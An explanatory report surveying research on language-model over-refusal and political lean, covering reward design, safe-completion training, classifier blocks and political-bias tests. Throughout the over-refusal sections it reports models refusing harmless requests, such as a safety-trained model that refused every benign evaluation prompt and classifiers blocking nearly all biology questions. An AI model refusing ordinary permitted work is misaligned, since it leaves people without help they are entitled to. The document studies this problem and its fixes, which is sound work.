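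A single vector is probably too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that description, and *EmoRSS* (2026) uses 32 dimensions instead of one to try to reduce over-refusal of emotionally worded requests. Another approach changes how the model picks its words. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model is about to refuse, its likely next words often include ones that would begin a normal answer. Adjusting the probabilities at that point reduced over-refusal while maintaining safety.

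### Better grading during training

Preference data can cause extreme over-refusal by accident. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, trained at OpenAI with human safety ratings, that refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The raters had followed their instructions, but the instructions didn't say how often to include a bad refusal among the answers to harmless requests. Only a third of those requests had one, and the data as a whole contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety ratings made up just 1% of the reward model's data.

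The resulting reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. Answering those requests would have earned about as much reward, so the faulty reward hardly required the refusals, but training still produced them. The team added examples of bad refusals to the data and trained again. In a human evaluation, the new model refused about 15% of harmless requests and gave no unsafe answers.

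Mu and colleagues then replaced the human safety ratings with rules. A language model estimates the probability that simple statements about an answer are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "refuses". Their method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The weights depend on whether the request calls for a refusal, so refusing a harmless request directly lowers the reward. The table compares three large models on safe XSTest prompts and on unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

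| Training | Safe requests refused | Unsafe answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.5% | 30.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The paper combines safety and willingness to answer into a single score, on which the rules beat the human ratings by 97.1 to 91.7. But the rules lead to more unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals, so the choice depends on how bad each error is and on the mix of requests. Suppose again that an unsafe answer loses 9 points and a needless refusal loses 1. Compared with human ratings, the rules then lose about 0.34 points more per unsafe request and 0.04 fewer per safe one. They are therefore better only if there are more than about 8.5 safe requests for every unsafe one. A general chatbot surely gets that many, but a service that attracts many suspicious requests might not.

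Two further experiments distinguish between getting better at recognising harmful requests and becoming more or less cautious. With a larger grader, a trained model of the same size refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about equally safe. The larger grader judged the statements more accurately, so the reward more often penalised the answers that deserved it. When the team instead changed the ratio of harmful to harmless requests in training, safety and over-refusal rose and fell together. This ratio affects how much each kind of mistake counts in the objective.

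### Judging the answer instead of the request

The decision rule allowed only full help or refusal. Suppose the model can also give a general answer, with a penalty of 0.3 points if the user is harmless and 0.5 if they are not. For a request with a 20% chance of being harmful, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34, compared with 0.8 for refusing and 1.8 for helping fully. The best policy is now to give all 100 users a general answer. Over-refusal no longer follows from the same penalties for full help and refusal, though 80 harmless users get less than they asked for.

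OpenAI built this option into the training of GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer to a safety-related request a score for helpfulness and a score for safety, both between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Under the newer training, a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward, while a refusal that offers a good alternative can get more. Earlier training had rewarded models for correctly deciding whether to refuse, which made their decisions depend too much on how a request was worded. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full details for igniting a firework compound when the request looked like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same numbers to a user who asked how to "light a pyrogen at a distance".

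To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. On about 9,000 prompts based on ChatGPT traffic, the new version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe on the other prompts. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%.

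The evidence about over-refusal is weaker. The automated tests rated the helpfulness of safe answers only, on a four-point scale, and the gain on clearly harmless requests was small. The largest gain, over one point, was on malicious requests, where the new model could score better just by explaining its refusal and suggesting something else. o3 would also have served a licensed pyrotechnician better, since GPT-5 declined to give the numbers even for the engineering version.

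Safe-completion training changes the objective, and OpenAI also changed its policy on what the model may answer. The old policy on wrongdoing ruled out requests that came too close to asking for advice or instructions. The new one rules out answers that would make harm materially easier, so an overview of common car-theft methods is now acceptable. Some refusals that were correct under the old policy therefore count as over-refusals under the new one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research in the same direction, but its own method leaves the refusal boundary unchanged and makes the refusals more constructive.

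### Over-refusal in 2026

Current over-refusal rates vary greatly by subject and by what is being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But outside testers of Fable 5 had many requests blocked. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another company, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead.

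The two findings are compatible because separate programs, called classifiers, screen requests to Fable 5. A classifier can block a harmless biology question that the model itself would answer, so changing the model's training objective wouldn't remove this kind of over-refusal. In August, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85% but continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also help an attacker (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

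Anthropic's choices for the next version follow the logic of the decision rule. Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. If the cost of helping with harm rises from 9 to 99, the threshold for refusing falls from 10% to 1%, and a developer with the same aims should refuse more. Even so, Fable 5.1 launched with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had, after Anthropic updated the safeguards. [*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*]

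Models without such a screen can face the same trade-off.

On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

Over-refusal is also common in models that take audio input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested them on harmless requests that seem harmful and found average refusal rates of 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. Every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background, so many of these refusals came from missing or misunderstood context.

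## Political lean

Three tests in 2026 gave very different results for the political lean of OpenAI's GPT models. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts about Swedish political issues. In a Washington Post test, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. When researchers told GPT-6.1 Sol to choose between candidates in American elections, it nearly always chose the Democrat. The tests used different versions of GPT and set different tasks, so we need to know what each one measures before looking for the cause of a lean.

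### Making a model choose

Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, ran the election test. It asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked about each race three times, let the models search the web, and told them not to hedge. The Chinese-language article *Does AI Have Party Leanings Too?* (Lin, 2026) gives the full counts. When GPT picked a candidate from one of the two main parties, it picked the Democrat 97% of the time, while Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. As shares of all answers, including refusals and other candidates, the figures fall to 75% and 66%.

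The models often picked candidates who were unlikely to win. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Some of the lean may come from the web search, since Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so we can't tell which led to the refusals. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question, so ordinary users would probably not see these picks.

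Older studies mostly gave models political questionnaires written for people. *POW* (2025) recounts work by David Rozado in which 14 of 15 such tests placed ChatGPT on the left. Röttger and colleagues criticised the method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found that models answered differently when not forced to pick an option, and that small changes in wording could change the answers.

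The political lean of recent models seems steadier. The Russian site SecurityLab described a test in July 2026 in which 16 leading models answered the same questionnaire dozens of times. Reordering and rewording the questions barely changed the results, and 15 of the models consistently came out on the left.

A model that scores consistently on one questionnaire may score differently on another. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) gave models two surveys, and most of the instruction-tuned models showed different amounts of bias on each. Model size made little difference. By contrast, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found that larger models leaned further left on the Wahl-O-Mat, a quiz that matches German voters with parties, and that the language of the questions also affected the results.

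A score near the centre is also ambiguous, because a model that answered at random would get one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests that the smallest models may look centrist for roughly this reason.

### Asking for ordinary answers

The Chalmers team gave six models writing tasks instead of questionnaires. The tasks were of 77 kinds, such as analyses and social media posts, and covered 107 issues. The team compared the resulting 148,000 texts with the positions of Swedish parties. Five of the models usually ended up near the centre, but Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender. The political centre differs between Sweden and the United States, however, so the same text could look neutral in one country and slanted in the other.

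Another way to measure slant is to ask readers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of models' answers to 30 political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived most models as leaning left. A developer can learn from such ratings how the answers come across, but readers may also perceive a slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

The Washington Post tested chatbots for political bias using questions drawn from research at Dartmouth and Stanford, and classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 57% of the time. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than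 any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Answers were limited to 30 words, which might have forced the models to leave one side out. But Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90% of its answers, according to AInauten's summary of the test, so the limit can't fully explain the other models' results.

Developers have built tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. GPT-5 scored the answers for five faults:

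- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal prompts distorted the answers more than equally charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

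Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides of a topic, such as requests for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another defending a Republican policy. A model counts as even-handed if it helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Claude models had a system prompt that asked for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

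Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 comparison and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of a sample, more often than human graders agreed with one another in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the two graders differed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

These scores don't contradict the worse results elsewhere, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one when asked for its own view. A lean found in one test therefore may not appear in another, and if it does, it may have a different cause.

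### Do the facts favour one side?

If the facts on some political questions support one side, a truthful model will agree with that side more often. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentions studies in which models that focus on accuracy appeared biased for this reason.

Suppose a quiz has 100 factual questions, each with one answer that people on the left tend to give and another that people on the right tend to give. If the left's answer is correct on 60 questions and the right's on the other 40, a perfectly accurate model will give the left's answer more often. A left lean on this quiz therefore follows from truthfulness, and to remove it the model would have to get at least ten questions wrong.

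The direction of the apparent lean depends on which questions the quiz includes, though. The finding that human activity causes global warming tends to suit the left's energy policy, while the finding that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity tends to suit the right's. A quiz with more questions whose correct answers suit the right could make the same model look right-wing.

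A better measure for factual questions is whether a model's mistakes favour one side. A perfectly accurate model makes no mistakes, so by this measure it has no lean. If a model wrongly sides with the left on eight questions and with the right on two, it leans left, and correcting its mistakes would make it more accurate and less biased.

Many political disputes also involve values. People can agree on how much revenue a tax would raise and whom it would affect, and still disagree about whether to introduce it. A model that recommends the tax and a model that opposes it could make the same factual claims, so truthfulness doesn't require either recommendation.

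### Reward models trained on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a link that doesn't follow from this argument. They first tested three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preference data, on TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less regulation to promote innovation and growth. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was bigger in larger models, but the three also differed in their data and training methods.

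Preference data mixes many aims, so the team then trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods
- FEVER, claims about people, places and other subjects, based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, science questions
- about 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

They trained Pythia models of three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) on each dataset, with five different splits into training and test data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward model favoured the left-leaning statements on average. The larger models usually leaned further left. This is better evidence about size than the first comparison, because the Pythia models come from one family and learned from the same facts.

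The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the average reward for right-leaning statements minus the average for left-leaning ones, calculated by adding the paper's overall effect to its adjustment for that topic. A negative number means the left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Topic | Preference-trained | Truth-trained |
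|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The facts alone don't convincingly explain why the truth-trained models leaned left. If the models leaned left because the facts favour the left, we would expect the largest gap on a topic with a well-established factual answer, such as climate change. But the gap was more than three times as large for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The models also favoured the right on the death penalty, which is largely a moral question.

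Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that the truth datasets contained political material. A keyword search, followed by a manual check, found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. SciQ, for example, had 35 examples about climate change. The team removed the political content it had found before training the models in the table, and those models still leaned left.

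The second possible explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalise the word. The team trained a simple classifier that sees only sequences of up to three words on the same facts. Its lean resembled that of the neural models on the GPT-4 and Gemini statements, so style may explain the result there. There was no clear relationship on the other three datasets, but a classifier this simple could miss subtler differences in style.

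The political statements may also contribute to the lean. Fulay and colleagues had a small Gemma model label them. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements a 0.81 probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones a 0.65 probability of being conservative. The team also noticed that some right-leaning statements used language more typical of the left. The pairs are therefore not perfect mirror images, though it isn't obvious why this would favour the left.

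No one has yet explained where the lean comes from. The reward models may have inherited it from pretraining, as the Gemma and Llama reward models inherited their preferences for love or freedom. Training on facts might then teach a model to reward whatever sounds like the statements presented as true in its pretraining text. Researchers could test this by training a starting model with different politics on the same facts. If the lean changed and accuracy did not, the lean would come from the starting model.

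Whatever its cause, the political lean doesn't necessarily follow from the truth datasets. After Fulay and colleagues filtered them, the datasets contained almost nothing about politics, so a reward model could rank every fact correctly and rank the political statements either way. The team studied only reward models and didn't train a chat model to see whether it would lean too.

### Avoiding harm

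Developers also train models not to demean people or help anyone harass them. If requests from one side of a debate look more like abuse, a cautious model will refuse them more often or add more warnings. Fulay and colleagues note that alignment datasets often target helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, which makes it hard to tell which one shifts a model's political lean.

The decision rule for refusals shows how a political lean could follow from the training objective even if the penalties have nothing to do with politics. Suppose that 12% of requests to argue one side of an issue are really attempts to get abusive text, compared with 4% for the other side. If the penalties favour refusing whenever the chance of abuse is above 10%, as in the over-refusal example, a model that can't tell which requests are abusive does best by refusing every request to argue the first side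 and none to argue the second.

A model that recognises abuse can avoid both the political lean and over-refusal by refusing only the abusive requests on each side. Current models seem able to do something like this, although the evidence here comes from their own developers. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of political requests and was even-handed on 95% of pairs. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) says that Palmyra x6, a model from the company Writer, presented both sides on 80% of the Washington Post's questions and scored 88% for safety on toxic content.

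The argument is stronger if "harm" includes the effects of policies. One person may count deportations as harm, and another may count crimes that stricter border controls could have prevented. A rule that penalises only arguments for stricter controls, or only arguments for looser ones, does entail a political lean, but that lean comes from its author's choice of which harms to count.

### Can any answer be neutral?

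*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that a model can't avoid taking a position on a political topic. Refusing to answer can also favour a side, and even a list of arguments requires somebody to decide which ones to include and what to call the policy.

Philosophers made similar arguments about the state. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains that John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and considered neutral effects impossible. Even if a model summarises two parties' tax plans accurately and fairly, the summary may well win votes for one of them.

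This argument seems right about effects, but it doesn't explain the lean that researchers have measured. Even if every answer must slightly favour somebody, the answers could favour the left on one question and the right on the next, so the argument predicts neither a consistent direction nor a particular size. It applies equally to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, yet one gave both sides more than 90% of the time and the other gave only the left's arguments 80% of the time.

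Fisher and colleagues discuss ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, being open about a slant, and offering users a range of models. Each has drawbacks. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that refusal scored perfectly on safety but poorly on usefulness, while presenting many views was fair but risked overwhelming the reader.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a standard that developers could measure. They would ask people on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choose the answer whose lowest approval rating from any side is highest. If 90% of the left and 40% of the right approve of one answer, and 70% and 65% approve of another, the second is better because its lower figure is 65% instead of 40%. The rule gives developers something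 definite to improve, although it doesn't make an answer neutral in its effects, and the surveys would give different results in different countries.

### Where the lean enters training

Comparisons between training stages give mixed results. *Only a Little to the Left* found that base models scored close to zero and that instruction tuning moved all three open model families it tested to the left. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues in which base models leaned right and shifted left after fine-tuning. But base models often fail to answer the question, so their scores are uncertain, and a score near zero may be mostly noise.

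Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though more weakly. They collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 policy statements, using many different wordings, and compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with those in the training data.

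They also used language models to classify samples of the training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Olmo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Post-training data contained less political content, but that content leaned further left. Across the eight issues, the positions in each stage's data correlated with those of the resulting Olmo 3 model at 0.91 to 0.96.

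These correlations can't show which data caused the lean. The average correlation between different model families' pretraining datasets was 0.96, so a model would match another family's data almost as well as its own. Rosser and Lee's experiment is also evidence against attributing the lean simply to political documents, since their Olmo 3 model leaned liberal after fine-tuning on coding problems alone.

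A model hardly needs a political lean to copy the fine-tuning data either. Suppose, to simplify, that each political document involves one choice between left and right, after which the text itself shows its slant. If a model chose each side half the time instead of matching the 6.3-to-1 ratio, its loss would be about 0.29 higher on each political document (in natural-log units). Only 2.6% of the documents are political, so its average loss would rise by about 0.008 per document, a tiny fraction of the loss on a text of several hundred words. Training may still pick up the lean, even though doing so barely reduces the loss.

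Post-training has a clearer effect on attitudes to countries. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that six of seven base models were close to neutral, and that their post-trained versions were not. Alibaba's Qwen is the clearest example. Although it had learned mainly from Chinese text, its base model scored −0.15 for favouring China, on a log-odds scale where zero is neutral. Its chat model scored +2.91. The exception was GLM 4, whose preferences between countries became weaker after post-training. These results concern countries rather than left and right, but they show that a company's post-training can create a political preference that pretraining did not.

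### Changing the lean on purpose

If a developer can reverse a model's political lean with a little extra training, a capable assistant is unlikely to need that lean. *POW* reports that Rozado shifted models' politics by fine-tuning them on politically aligned text. The company Writer built Palmyra x6 by fine-tuning the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and Palmyra x6 gave both sides more often than GLM-5.2 did. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written traits, including not being identifiable as liberal or conservative.

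A model's political lean does not always match its developer's stated aim. The social media platform Gab says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, yet in the Washington Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

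A change in a model's score on a political test doesn't show whether the model stayed accurate. A model could move to the right by recommending lower taxes, which need not involve a false claim, or by denying that humans cause global warming, which is false. It could move to the left by recommending higher taxes or by exaggerating the dangers of nuclear power. Anyone who wants to use a reversed model as a counterexample should therefore test its factual accuracy separately, including on questions where the facts favour the left and questions where they favour the right. Even-handedness scores don't measure accuracy, because a model can write equally persuasive essays for both sides and make false claims in each.

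### Factual questions and value questions

On a factual question with a clear answer, truthfulness requires the model to agree with whichever side is right. A developer can remove the resulting lean only by making the model less accurate, so an even split between the parties is the wrong goal. But a lean that comes from mistakes favouring one side is incidental, because truthfulness doesn't require those mistakes.

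On value questions, a political lean is incidental to the objective of truthfulness. It is also incidental to avoiding harm if the developer defines harm without reference to either side's policies. Gemini's answers in the Washington Post's test are good evidence that a leading model can present both sides nearly every time. A lean could still follow from a narrower objective, such as winning the approval of a particular group of raters. If most of those raters share a political outlook and prefer answers that express it, the model that earns the most approval will express it too.
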